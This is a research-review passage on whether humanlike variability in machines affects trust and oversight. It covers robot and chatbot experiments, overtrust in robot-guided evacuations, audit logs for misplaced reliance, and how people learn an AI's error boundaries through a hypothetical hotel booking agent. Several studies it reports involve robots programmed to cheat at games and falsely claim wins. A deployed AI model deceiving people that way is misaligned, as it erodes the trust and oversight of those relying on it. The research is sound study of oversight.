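The researchers distinguished the spread of the reaction times from the shape of their distribution. Suppose one robot presses after 350 milliseconds half the time and after 450 the other half. Another presses after 375 milliseconds four times out of five and after 500 the fifth time. Both average 400 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 50. But only the second robot's times are distributed roughly like a person's, which cluster at the fast end with a few slower ones.

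The program's reaction times fell within the human range but were not distributed the way human reaction times are. According to *Human-like features in robot behaviour*, an article from the team's institute, IIT, the researchers made the program by slightly varying an average human profile.

Participants recognised the human operator more often than chance would predict. When the program was in control, they couldn't tell, so it passed what the researchers call a nonverbal Turing test. The program and the person may still have seemed different. If participants had answered "human" in 60% of the sessions with a human operator and 50% of those with the program (these figures are invented), both results would hold, but people would still have been picking up some difference, possibly in the shape of the distribution.

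Both versions of the robot varied, which is the bigger problem for the argument against variability. Without a version that always took the same time, the experiment can't show how much the variation contributed. People may have used other cues too. In *A Non-Verbal Turing Test* (2011), people judged from gaze alone whether a cooperative partner was human, and they based this on whether the partner's gaze reacted to their own. iCub's program may have offered a similar cue, because it took account of how quickly its human partner responded, according to Popular Science's *How an AI managed to confuse humans in an imitation game*.

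Wykowska said in an interview for Wells's *A new robotic twist on the “Turing test” fools human subjects* that humanlike behaviour may help robots that work alongside people, but that a robot used only as a tool in an operating room is safer when it is more predictable.

### Why unpredictable machines seem to have minds

The evidence on anthropomorphism comes mostly from studies of unpredictability. In Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, the psychologist Nicholas Epley gives the example of a driver who thinks nothing of a car when it starts but gets angry at it when it doesn't, as if it had a mind.

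Waytz (2013) describes the proposed mechanism in *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*. People want to understand, predict and control what is around them, a drive psychologists call effectance motivation. A mechanical account of a thing is enough while it behaves as expected, but when that account fails, people fall back on the model they know best, themselves and other people. They ask what the thing wants and believes, and expect it to act accordingly. In one experiment, people who controlled an electromagnet that moved marbles rarely described the marbles as having intentions, while people who only watched did so significantly more often.

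In *Making sense by making sentient* (2010), Waytz and colleagues found that people attributed more of a mind to their computers the more often the computers malfunctioned. In three further studies, people attributed more mental states to unpredictable gadgets and robots than to predictable ones, and the unpredictable ones also produced more activity in brain regions used to think about other minds.

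In another of their studies, everyone watched videos of a robot, but only some participants earned money for predicting what it would do. The paid participants anthropomorphised it more. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because the researchers changed only the reason to predict the robot, not its behaviour. The result may also apply to supervisors, whose job is to predict a machine.

Eyssel, Kuchenbrandt and Bobinger (2011), in *Effects of anticipated human-robot interaction and predictability of robot behavior*, found that merely expecting to interact with an unpredictable robot led people to anthropomorphise it more and accept it more readily.

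People may be less accepting when a robot makes mistakes. In *Do as I say* (Mubin and Bartneck, 2015), 23 people steered LEGO robots around a course with spoken commands. The unpredictable robots got three in every ten commands wrong, at random points. People rated them as more humanlike than the predictable robots, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.07).

People also had less patience with the unpredictable robots. After each round, the researchers asked participants to help calibrate the robot's speech system by listening to pairs of tones until they heard two that matched. No pair matched, so the task measured how long people would keep trying, and they gave up sooner for an unpredictable robot. Some of the predictable robots were faulty too, but always in the same way; one, for example, turned left whenever it heard "turn right". Some participants stopped using the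 faulty command.

In several of these studies, the unpredictable machine also malfunctioned, so part of the effect may come from things going wrong. Waytz describes experiments in which people who lost money in a game were more likely to infer that their opponent was an intentional agent and not a mindless computer. Clerk's changing greetings cause no losses, so they may do less to make it seem human than these studies suggest.

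### Surprises that serve a purpose

Experiments with cheating robots suggest that surprise isn't enough to make a machine seem to have intentions. In 2010, Short and colleagues had people play 20 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a humanoid robot. Hart, a co-author, describes three versions of the robot in the lecture *Autonomous Intelligent Robotics*. One played fairly, and people got bored. Another announced three times that it had won when it had lost or tied, and people took this for a malfunction. The third also changed its hand to the winning gesture as it made the false announcement. People saw this as cheating, became more engaged in the game and attributed more agency to the robot, meaning they saw it as acting on its own intentions.

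Litoiu and colleagues later had the robot change its gesture to win, to lose or to tie, as Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues (2020) recount in *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot*. People were more likely to see the robot as an agent if it cheated to win than if it cheated to lose or tie. A robot that cheats to lose is surely no easier to predict, so unpredictability can't explain the difference.

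Yasuda and colleagues then compared cheating with other surprises. Eighty people each played 30 rounds, and in two of them the robot cheated, swore, insulted the player or stopped to stretch its hand, depending on the group. Players reacted strongly to the swearing and the insults, often with amusement. But only the cheating group was significantly more likely than the stretching group to describe the robot as an agent. The cheating group also spoke 35% of its words during the two rounds in which the robot cheated, while the stretching group spoke 7% of its words during the two rounds with a stretch.

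With only 20 people in each group, the study couldn't establish that cheating raised perceived agency more than swearing or insults did. Stretching was also a demanding comparison, because a robot that says it needs to stretch its hand already sounds rather human.

These results suggest that the mechanism needs a second condition. People seem to infer an intention when a mechanical explanation fails *and* some intention would explain the behaviour. Wanting to win would explain why a robot changed its gesture, but a robot that only announces the wrong result looks broken. The participant in the tea-order study who said an erratic arm "tricked me" had also found a motive that fitted the movement.

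If this is right, Clerk's varied greetings should do little to make it seem human, because "it has several greetings" is an adequate mechanical explanation. But if Clerk gives one guest a refund and refuses another, that may lead people to think it likes some guests more than others. Variation in commitments may therefore make an agent seem more human than variation in manner does. This is a guess based on games with robots, and it would need testing on software agents.

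Behaviour that makes a machine seem to have a mind can also make people trust it less. In *Smart Human, Smarter Robot*, Ullman, Leite and colleagues (2014) showed people videos of the board game Battleship in which one player, a human or a robot, either followed the rules or cheated by moving a ship out of the line of fire. When the robot cheated, its average rating for intentionality rose from 4.91 to 5.29 on a seven-point scale, but its rating for trustworthiness fell from 5.63 to 2.36. The fall in trust is unsurprising, since people distrust cheats.

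### Chatbots in ten countries

Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, tested the effect of seeming human on trust with far more people. They first had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes and then describe what had made it seem human or not. About 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24% whether the chatbot understood their point of view, and 23% how fast it replied. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. This suggests that some people notice timing, but their answers were about how fast the replies came, not how much the speed varied.

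The main experiment had 2,400 participants, 400 each from Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. All knew they were talking to a language model. The researchers varied two bundles of features, and each participant got one of the four combinations.

- *Design.* The humanlike version varied its response speed and the length of its replies, wrote informally, used emojis, and had a human icon and a name such as Alex. The machinelike version had a robot icon and replied quickly, neutrally and consistently.
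- *Sociability.* The sociable version was warm and empathetic, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. The other version kept to facts and the task.

On a five-point scale of how human the chatbot seemed, humanlike design raised the average rating by 0.20, sociability by 0.18, and the two together by 0.39. The humanlike design included variation in manner, but every version that varied its timing also had the emojis and the name, so there is no way to tell how much of the 0.20 came from variation.

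People sent more messages to the humanlike chatbot, by about a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.25). To measure trust, the researchers gave each participant 100 points worth real money and let them send any number to the chatbot. The points sent were tripled, and the chatbot decided how many to return. People sent almost exactly as many points to the most humanlike version as to the least humanlike one (d = 0.002). With about 600 people in each group, the researchers could rule out a difference as large as d = 0.20. Self-reported trust didn't rise overall either.

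Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suspect that trust didn't change because the humanlike chatbot didn't seem any more competent or intelligent. If so, a humanlike manner would raise trust only when it also made a machine look more capable.

The results differed between countries. The most humanlike version seemed significantly more human than the least humanlike one in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan. Brazilians reported trusting the humanlike chatbot more, and were more inclined to use it again and to see it as a friend. In Japan, humanlike design without the added sociability lowered reported trust. Each version had only about 100 users in each country, and the researchers treat these comparisons as exploratory.

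The points game also differs from the supervisor's problem. Participants knew that the chatbot was trying to maximise its own points, so the game measured whether they expected it to be generous, whereas the supervisor needs to know whether Clerk will get a booking right. The chats were about everyday subjects such as food, where misplaced trust does little harm.

In *Robot Learning from Human Demonstrations*, Kenan, Bremner and Giuliani (2026) had 21 people watch a simulated robot arm write letters in a style it had learned from human writers. On average, they rated it 71.5 out of 100 for human-likeness. Of the statements about the effects of humanlike motion, they agreed least with the one about trust, at 3.24 on a scale where 3 is the midpoint. The study had no machinelike robot for comparison, so it can't show that human-likeness changed anyone's trust.

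The handwriting is more useful as evidence about variation because the researchers averaged many people's strokes into a single movement for each letter, so the arm's movements didn't vary from run to run. It still looked fairly human, which suggests that removing variation from a machine won't necessarily stop people from anthropomorphising it.

### Why the two effects can't be multiplied

The two claims can be combined by multiplication only if both refer to the same kind of human-likeness in the same kind of machine, and if variation affects trust in no other way. Under those conditions, if variation raised human-likeness by *a* units and each unit raised trust by *b*, variation would raise trust by *ab*.

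Two positive links don't even guarantee a positive result. Suppose variation has a correlation of 0.5 with seeming human, and seeming human has a correlation of 0.5 with trust. The correlation between variation and trust can then be anything from −0.5 to 1. For positive correlations *a* and *b*, the possible range is

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

and the result is certain to be positive only when a² + b² is greater than 1. The effects in the chatbot experiment are nowhere near that strong. The LEGO robots suggest how the overall effect could turn out negative, since random errors may make a robot seem more human while costing it people's patience.

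The studies also measured different things:

| Study | Machine | What differed | Measure of seeming human | Measure closest to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ciardo and colleagues | Humanoid robot | Human or program in control | Guess about who was in control | None |
| Eyssel and colleagues | Robot people expected to meet | Predictability | Anthropomorphism | Acceptance |
| Mubin and Bartneck | LEGO robots | Random or consistent behaviour | Rated human-likeness | Patience with a dull task |
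| Ullman and colleagues | Humanoid robot on video | Cheating | Rated intentionality | Rated honesty, fairness and trustworthiness |
| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | Chatbot | Design and sociability | Rated human-likeness | Points sent, and rated trust |
| Kenan and colleagues | Simulated robot arm | Nothing | Rated human-likeness | Agreement with a statement |

None of these studies changed only a machine's timing or wording and then measured how much people relied on its work. At the hotel, such a study would give some supervisors a Clerk with varying pauses and others a Clerk with fixed pauses, then count the bad bookings each group let through.

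Anthropomorphism could also weaken oversight without raising trust. In another study from 2010, Waytz and colleagues showed participants a puppy, a humanoid robot, an alarm clock that moved around and some moving shapes. Participants described two of these as if they were human and the other two objectively. They felt they understood the humanised ones better and could better predict their behaviour, but Waytz says it is unclear whether they really could. A supervisor who thinks of Clerk as a careful colleague might likewise feel sure which chats need attention, yet be no better at picking them out.

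## Overtrust and how it can be detected

To detect overtrust, an observer has to compare what a person does with how reliable the machine is on the task at hand. If the hotel's supervisor lets nearly every one of Clerk's bookings through, the supervisor may be careless, or may be right to trust a good agent.

### Trust is an attitude and reliance is an act

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is an act, such as leaving an autopilot on or letting a booking go through. Trust makes reliance more likely, but workload, time pressure and self-confidence also affect reliance. With forty chats open, the supervisor may let bookings through because there is no time to check them.

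People can even rely on a machine they suspect. Wagner, in *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, describes a 2017 experiment by Booth and colleagues on whether students would open a secure door for a robot. Fifteen people said afterwards that they had thought the robot might have a bomb, and 13 of them let it in anyway.

Trust is *calibrated* when it matches what the machine can do. *Overtrust* exceeds the machine's capabilities, and *undertrust*, which Lee and See call distrust, falls short of them. Their example of overtrust is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew didn't intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Researchers often also use "overtrust" to mean relying on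 a system more than its reliability on the task justifies, because they can observe reliance directly.

Overtrust has to be judged task by task, because trust can be right on average and wrong for every kind of task. Suppose an agent gets 90% of requests right and all its failures are group bookings. A supervisor who expects it to get 90% of every kind of request right overtrusts it on group bookings and slightly undertrusts it on everything else. In Lee and See's terms, this trust lacks functional specificity, meaning that it doesn't distinguish between the machine's functions. Trust can also lack temporal specificity, if it stays the same when the machine performs worse for a while. And it can have poor resolution, if large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust.

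### A robot guide in a staged fire

The best-known evidence of overtrust in robots comes from a staged fire that Robinette, Li and colleagues describe in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each participant to a conference room to fill in a survey. It took 13 of the 26 participants there directly. It led the other 13 into the wrong room first and circled twice. While each participant was in the conference room, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the robot pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in by.

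All 26 participants followed the robot. The team then tested worse robot failures with 16 more people. Five watched the robot break down and followed it anyway, as Computerworld (2016) reported. For another five, the robot was immobilised. For the last six, it pointed to a dark room with furniture blocking the entrance. Two of them went in and two stayed with the robot instead of evacuating, according to the Daily Dot. Participants questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself.

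This result is a problem for both sides of the argument about variability. The participants who saw the agent drive into the wrong room acted just like those who hadn't, so visible failures don't necessarily keep a supervisor alert. Supporters of humanlike variation argue that a hesitation can warn an observer of trouble, but driving into the wrong room is a much clearer warning, and it didn't change what people did.

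The samples were small, though. If only 75% of people would follow a guide that had just blundered, a group of 13 would still all follow it about one time in forty. And because everyone in both groups followed the robot, the experiment can't show whether the blunders lowered trust slightly without changing behavior. Following the robot also wasn't clearly a mistake in the main experiment, since the hallway people had come through was full of smoke. The dark room is a better example of overtrust, but only six people faced it.

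Participants may also have followed the robot for reasons that had little to do with trust. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers suggested that people might have felt no real danger, been polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. Wagner, one of the researchers, notes that participants rated the emergency low for realism and that few noticed the exit sign. However, participants did say that they trusted the robot.

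*Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023) describes a larger experiment in which researchers set off a smoke alarm near 112 unsuspecting people, under various conditions, and a robot offered to lead them to a more distant, less familiar exit. About 95% followed it. If that is the usual rate, 26 out of 26 is unsurprising, and the earlier mistakes may have made little difference.

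### When mistakes did lower trust

People were less forgiving in a virtual building. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, had people escape from two computer mazes and asked before each one whether they wanted a robot guide. In the first maze, the robot either went straight to the exit, took a long way round, or stopped in a corner with no exit in sight. In one version of the experiment, people could earn a one-dollar bonus that shrank after 30 seconds. In the other, they were asked to imagine an emergency that they would survive only if they got out within 60 seconds.

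The table covers people who chose the robot for the first maze, 30 with good guidance and 60 with bad guidance in each version.

| Version | Guidance in the first maze | Chose the robot again | Said they trusted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus | Good | 83% | 80% |
| Bonus | Bad | 70% | 40% |
| Emergency | Good | 97% | 90% |
| Emergency | Bad | about 50% | just over a third |

Bad guidance sharply reduced stated trust in both versions, but it clearly reduced use of the robot only in the emergency. The 13-point difference in use in the bonus version could easily be due to chance. In that version, 42 people used the robot again after it had guided them badly. Of these, 20 didn't say they trusted it, and 12 of those 20 gave curiosity as their reason. Someone who measured trust only by counting users would have counted all 42 as trusting the robot.

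It is hard to say why half the people in the virtual emergency abandoned a robot that had guided them badly, when nobody did in the real corridor. People in the maze had just died in the simulation because of the robot's mistake, and they were about to repeat the same task. In the corridor, the mistake had only briefly delayed people on their way to a survey. They might have thought that a robot that was bad at finding conference rooms could still know the way out of a fire. The maze also explicitly gave people the choice of using the robot, while people in the corridor had to turn away from a machine that was gesturing at them. Robinette and colleagues point out that people have complied with physical robots before. In a 2015 experiment by Salem and colleagues, participants carried out a robot's odd request despite its errors.

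A fault can lower trust only if people notice it. In pilot tests, Robinette and colleagues tried and then dropped two faulty robot behaviours. One robot searched the whole building except the place where the exit was, then started again, and some participants followed it for more than 15 minutes. Another kept bumping into a wall near the exit, and people didn't realise that it had failed.

A robot's statements can also make people rely on it more. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) found in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* that explanations made people in a simulated emergency more likely to follow a robot when its directions differed from the movement of the crowd. In virtual evacuations that Wagner describes, apologies and promises repaired trust after bad guidance, although they don't improve a robot's navigation. They worked better just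 before people next decided whether to follow the robot than straight after the mistake.

### Reading trust from behaviour

Questionnaires may not reliably identify people who trust too much. Lee and See describe a study in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught more of its failures than low scorers did (53.4% compared with 18.7%). Some researchers therefore try to detect trust from how people move.

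Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability*, had 14 people mix chemicals with a robot arm. The chemicals, which participants thought were hazardous, were actually coarse salt. Each person did the task 16 times while the researchers varied the arm's speed, height and distance from the person. After every trial but the first, participants said whether the latest movement or their favourite so far did more to promote trust, which gave 210 comparisons in total.

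The researchers trained a model to predict these choices from behaviour, such as how soon people moved after the robot did, how much they attended to the task, and how closely their hand speed matched the arm's. It was right 84.07% of the time. Its AUC was 0.90, which means that given one trial where the person preferred the new movement and one where they preferred the old, the model scores the first higher 90% of the time. Reaction time influenced the predictions most, followed by attention to the task.

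The reported accuracy is probably inflated. Campagna and colleagues added 630 synthetic examples to the 210 real ones and labelled each synthetic example by a majority vote of its five nearest real neighbours. They appear to have done this before they set aside the test data. If so, some test examples got their labels from training examples. The training and test sets also seem to have included data from the same people, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model would work on new people.

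Even a perfect version of this model would not detect overtrust. It predicts which of two movements someone prefers, but not how much they trust the robot or whether the robot deserves that trust. A person may react quickly because they trust the robot, whether or not it is reliable. The signs of trust also differ from person to person. One participant was less attentive to the task when they trusted the robot more, and another was more attentive. At the hotel, a supervisor who opens fewer of Clerk's chats probably trusts it more, but the auditor still has to find out how often Clerk is wrong.

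### Comparing what people accept with what was right

Overtrust is easiest to see when the advice is worthless. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people had simulated control of an armed drone and got random advice from a robot. According to *Study*, an account from the researchers' university, UC Merced, the advice swayed participants even though the researchers had told them it could be wrong.

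Suppose there are two options, a person's first judgement is right with probability q, and they switch with probability s when the advice disagrees. Random advice disagrees half the time whether they were right or not, so their final accuracy is

q − s(q − ½)

Someone who starts at 70% and gives way to half the disagreements ends at 60%. Nothing about the advice justified any of those switches.

Most agents are right often enough that accepting their work is usually sensible. To find misplaced reliance, an auditor needs a log that records, for each output, the type of task, whether the person accepted the output, and whether it was correct.

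Say both of the hotel's agents get worse, and each now fails on 20% of requests. Fixed fails on every group booking, which make up a fifth of all requests, and on nothing else. Clerk fails at random. The supervisor accepts 90% of each agent's proposed bookings, whatever their kind, and handles the rest by hand. After 1,000 requests to each agent, the log looks like this:

| Agent and kind of request | Proposed | Wrong | Accepted | Accepted and wrong |
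|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, group bookings | 200 | 200 | 180 | 180 |
| Fixed, all others | 800 | 0 | 720 | 0 |
| Clerk, group bookings | 200 | 40 | 180 | 36 |
| Clerk, all others | 800 | 160 | 720 | 144 |

The supervisor accepted 900 bookings from each agent, 180 of them wrong, and was as likely to accept a wrong booking as a right one. Sorting Fixed's log by task makes the overtrust obvious, because the supervisor kept accepting group bookings even though they always failed. The same method doesn't reveal overtrust in Clerk, which fails equally often at every task.

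One might compare the 90% acceptance rate with the 80% success rate and conclude that the supervisor overtrusts both agents by ten points. That would be a mistake, because the right acceptance rate depends on what errors cost. Let r be the agent's success rate on some kind of request, G the gain from accepting a correct booking and L the loss from accepting a wrong one, both compared with handling the request by hand. Accepting is worthwhile when rG > (1 − r)L, or

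r > L / (G + L)

For Fixed's group bookings r is 0, so accepting them is wrong whatever the values of L and G, and all 180 acceptances were misplaced. For Clerk r is 0.8 on every booking. If L is less than four times G, the supervisor should have accepted everything, and the 100 rejections were undertrust. If L is more than four times G, the supervisor should have handled everything by hand, and all 900 acceptances were overtrust. In either case, the supervisor had no more reason to reject one of Clerk's bookings than another.

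An auditor can also see patterns in Clerk's log that aren't there. If the auditor sorts 250 bookings into 50 kinds with five in each, chance alone will produce about three kinds in which Clerk failed at least three times out of five. The auditor can also miss a real pattern, because failures can look random when the log leaves out their cause. If Clerk were failing whenever guests wrote late at night, the auditor would find the pattern by sorting the bookings by hour, but not by task.

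The supervisor has even less evidence. About one in nine supervisors would see no failures in Clerk's first ten bookings (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11) and might reasonably think it an excellent agent. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024) reports a virtual reality study in which people judged a robot's reliability before they had enough evidence.

Once an operator finds misplaced reliance in a log, they can try to correct it while people work. A warning that appears only on Fixed's group bookings would let the supervisor know when to check, but Clerk's warnings would have to appear on every booking or on none. Lee and See describe an experiment in which a display used brightness to show how reliable each source of information was, and people gave more weight to the reliable ones.

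Another remedy is to have the supervisor handle some of Clerk's requests by hand from time to time, which the hotel could do without knowing where Clerk fails. In a flight simulation, also in Lee and See's review, people who took over monitoring the engines for ten minutes were substantially better afterwards at noticing when the automation failed.

### Which kinds of variation hide overtrust

Variation in outcome hides overtrust when the failures are unrelated to anything recorded in the log, but it doesn't necessarily cause more overtrust. In industrial studies that Lee and See review, a small fault with unpredictable effects lowered trust more than a large constant fault, because people could learn to work around the constant one. Clerk's supervisor may therefore become warier than Fixed's. But if that supervisor is wary of every booking, they will check four good ones for every bad one,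 while Fixed's supervisor could avoid every error by checking one request in five.

Variation in the steps an AI system takes is a problem only if the log doesn't record them. If Clerk failed only when it asked about the room before checking availability, its failures would look random when sorted by task, and a reviewer would need to sort them by the order of its steps to see the pattern.

A system can vary its manner without hiding anything. If Fixed started choosing its greetings and pauses at random, every number in the table would stay the same as long as the supervisor accepted the same bookings. But the change in manner might affect which bookings the supervisor accepts. Humanlike chatbots didn't raise trust overall in the six-country experiment, but apologies and promises did lead people to rely again on a robot that had guided them badly.

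The auditor can check for such an effect by also recording the greeting and comparing how often the supervisor accepts wrong bookings after warm and curt greetings. If the agent picks its greetings at random, the comparison is as fair as a designed experiment, because the two groups of chats don't differ systematically in any other way.

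## How people learn where an AI fails

When each of the hotel's agents failed on 20% of requests, Fixed's supervisor could have avoided every bad booking by checking only the group bookings. But the supervisor would first have had to learn that Fixed failed on group bookings. People usually learn where an AI fails from the successes and failures they happen to see, and some patterns are much easier to work out than others.

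### Mental models and error boundaries

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, concentrate on one part of a person's mental model of a system, the part about when it will fail. They call the line between the cases a system gets right and the cases it gets wrong its *error boundary*. If h(x) is the system's output for an input x, the boundary is a function:

f(x, h(x)) = true if h(x) is correct, and false otherwise

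The person's mental model is another function, m(x′), which is true for the cases where they trust the system. Its input is x′ rather than x because people and machines often have different information. For instance, a doctor may know that a patient skips their medication, something the hospital's records don't mention. Wherever m and f disagree, the person either accepts a wrong output or rejects a right one.

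An error boundary is *parsimonious* if a few conditions describe it. "Fixed fails on group bookings" has one condition. "Fixed fails on group bookings at weekends and on single rooms paid for by voucher" has four and would take a supervisor much longer to discover.

A boundary is *stochastic* to the extent that its conditions don't separate the system's successes from its failures. If Fixed fails on every group booking and nothing else, the separation is perfect. If it gets one group booking in ten right, the boundary is slightly stochastic. When Clerk fails at random, no description of the request separates its failures from its successes.

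Failures can also look random when the machine never varies, if the observer can't see what causes them. For instance, Fixed might fail whenever the hotel's payment provider is slow. Removing run-to-run variation therefore doesn't guarantee that people can learn where a machine fails.

### Marvin on the assembly line

Bansal and colleagues used an online game to test how these properties affect learning. Workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, watched objects pass along an assembly line and decided whether each was defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer. The worker could accept it or press a "compute" button that always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one lost 16 cents.

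The researchers generated the correct answers at random, so nobody could learn to recognise a defect. Workers could earn much only by learning to predict when the AI, Marvin, was wrong from visible features such as size, colour and shape. The researchers hired 25 workers for each condition and dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who weren't trying.

For one worker, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. After losing money on a small red circle, the worker stopped trusting Marvin on small red circles but kept accepting its answers about small blue ones. The worker lost more money before learning to override those too, and began treating all small circles alike only after another mistake on a small red one. Most of the mistakes came before round 45.

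Workers scored higher when Marvin's errors could be described by one combination of features (such as red squares) than when the description needed two (such as red squares and small circles). They scored lower when the objects had more visible features. But they scored higher when a single combination included more features. "Small red squares" is a longer description than "red squares", but it covers fewer objects, so Marvin's errors were more specific.

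To test stochasticity, the researchers varied how often Marvin was wrong about objects that fitted the description and objects that didn't. The payoffs determine how much a worker would earn on average by accepting:

| Condition | Errors on objects that don't fit | Errors on objects that fit | Average from accepting, doesn't fit | Average from accepting, fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0% | 100% | +4 cents | −16 cents |
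| (0, 0.85) | 0% | 85% | +4 cents | −13 cents |
| (0, 0.7) | 0% | 70% | +4 cents | −10 cents |
| (0.15, 0.85) | 15% | 85% | +1 cent | −13 cents |

Accepting Marvin's answer breaks even when Marvin is right 80% of the time, because 0.8 × 4 = 0.2 × 16. The best strategy in every condition is therefore to press "compute" for objects that fit the description and accept Marvin's answer for the rest.

In the three conditions where Marvin erred only on objects on one side of the boundary, the share of workers choosing the best action rose during the game and reached 100%. In the fourth condition, where Marvin could err on either side, the share barely rose and stayed close to 50%.

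One explanation is that the two-sided boundary made errors less informative. If Marvin errs only on objects that fit the description, every error is a reliable clue. A worker who sees it fail on a small red circle and a small blue circle can look for what the two have in common. Suppose the description fits 20 objects in every 100. With the two-sided boundary, Marvin would get about 17 of those wrong, and 12 of the other 80. More than 40% of its errors would then be on objects that don't fit, and would mislead the worker about the description.

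The payoffs could also explain this result. With the same 100 objects, the best strategy earns $3.20 if Marvin errs only on objects that fit, but only 80 cents with the two-sided boundary. Always pressing "compute" earns nothing but avoids any risk of losing 16 cents. Some workers may have learned the two-sided boundary and decided that it wasn't worth acting on. So we can't tell from people's poor use of such an AI how much they had learned about it.

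In many rounds of the (0, 0.7) condition where Marvin was right, fewer than half the workers trusted it. Bansal and colleagues take this as a sign that stochastic errors make an AI harder to trust. But if the objects in those rounds fitted the description, accepting Marvin's recommendation would have lost 10 cents on average, so overriding it would have been the better bet even though Marvin happened to be right.

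The game was much simpler than supervising a booking agent. Its objects had a few visible features, Marvin was a classifier that chose between two labels, and workers got feedback after every decision. A guest's message has far more features, and the supervisor may not find out about a bad booking until the guest arrives. These differences should make the supervisor's job harder, although a supervisor also has months to learn.

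Bansal and colleagues advise developers choosing between two similarly accurate models to pick the one whose errors are less random. They add that giving up a little accuracy can be worthwhile if it helps people catch the remaining errors. Their evidence is about variation in outcomes, and the game they used included nothing comparable to a changing greeting.

### When an update moves the boundary

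A supervisor who has learned an AI's error boundary can still misjudge when to trust it if the developer changes the system. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who has learned to trust an AI's advice about elderly patients. The developer then releases an update that raises the AI's accuracy from 95% to 98% but introduces new errors on elderly patients. The doctor keeps trusting the advice about these patients, even though it has become less reliable.

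In a test of this, workers played 150 rounds of the Marvin game. Marvin started at 80% accuracy and was replaced halfway through with a version that was 85% accurate. Some workers got a new version that made no new kinds of error, and their scores improved. If the old one had failed on blue squares, for example, the new one might fail only on small blue squares. For other workers, the update introduced errors where Marvin had previously been right, and they did worse than workers who had no update.

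The researchers measure an update's *compatibility* as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

C = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version gets right)

Ordinary training doesn't keep compatibility (C) high. Retraining a simple statistical model for predicting deaths in hospital on 5,000 examples instead of 200 raised its AUC from 0.68 to 0.77. But C was only 0.40, so the better model was wrong in 60% of the cases the old one had got right. Penalising new errors during training raised compatibility, at first with little loss of accuracy.

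The same formula can measure the effect of run-to-run variation. Suppose Clerk has a 90% chance of getting any request right, independently each time. If it handles a batch of requests twice, the second run will get right, on average, only 90% of the requests that the first run got right. Clerk's compatibility with itself is therefore 0.9 even without an update, while Fixed's is 1. Clerk's variation is less dangerous than an update because a supervisor can learn to expect a 10% failure rate, but getting a particular request right once doesn't guarantee that Clerk will get it right again.

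### Telling people where the failures are

People who are slow to discover an error boundary could be told where it is. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar attempt, made in a programme on explainable AI run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The researchers trained an agent to play the Atari game Amidar, and it seemed to dodge its enemies skilfully. They wanted to explain its moves with statements such as "it went west to avoid the enemy". But when they changed the situation to test the agent, its reactions followed no consistent pattern.

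The agent's score fell sharply even when enemies were removed from the game. It had memorised good moves for the situations it usually met and had not learned a general rule, so there was no simple way to tell people when it would fail. A system could behave exactly the same way every time in familiar situations and still have no simple boundary between the situations it handles and those where it fails.

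In a later study, people with 50 to 100 hours of experience in the game StarCraft II decided when to hand over some of their forces to an AI. Explanations improved their mental models and their results, and the researchers found no evidence of significant improvement without them. An earlier version of the task had gone badly, partly because it needed an AI too nuanced to explain to a newcomer in an hour.

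The StarCraft II result and the Marvin experiments together suggest that a simpler, more consistent AI may make a better teammate than a slightly stronger one that people can't follow. This is an inference, because the StarCraft II result compares people with and without explanations rather than different AIs.

Language models have some failure patterns that people can learn. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) sorted school maths problems by the skill they required and looked for skills where a model got at least a third of its answers wrong. GPT-3.5 Turbo had five such skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%. Most of the errors were scattered among skills where the models usually succeeded, so, as with the two-sided Marvin, even someone who knew the patterns perfectly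 would have missed them.

The researchers then had 20 people judge whether to use an older model for each of 20 questions, taught them the model's strengths and weaknesses, and had them judge the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 people became better at predicting the model's failures. But the study had no untaught group for comparison, and the participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. Teaching also made predictions worse on some topics. For questions about moral scenarios, accuracy at predicting failures fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because people applied descriptions that didn't fit.

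### Easy errors, hard errors and slow learning

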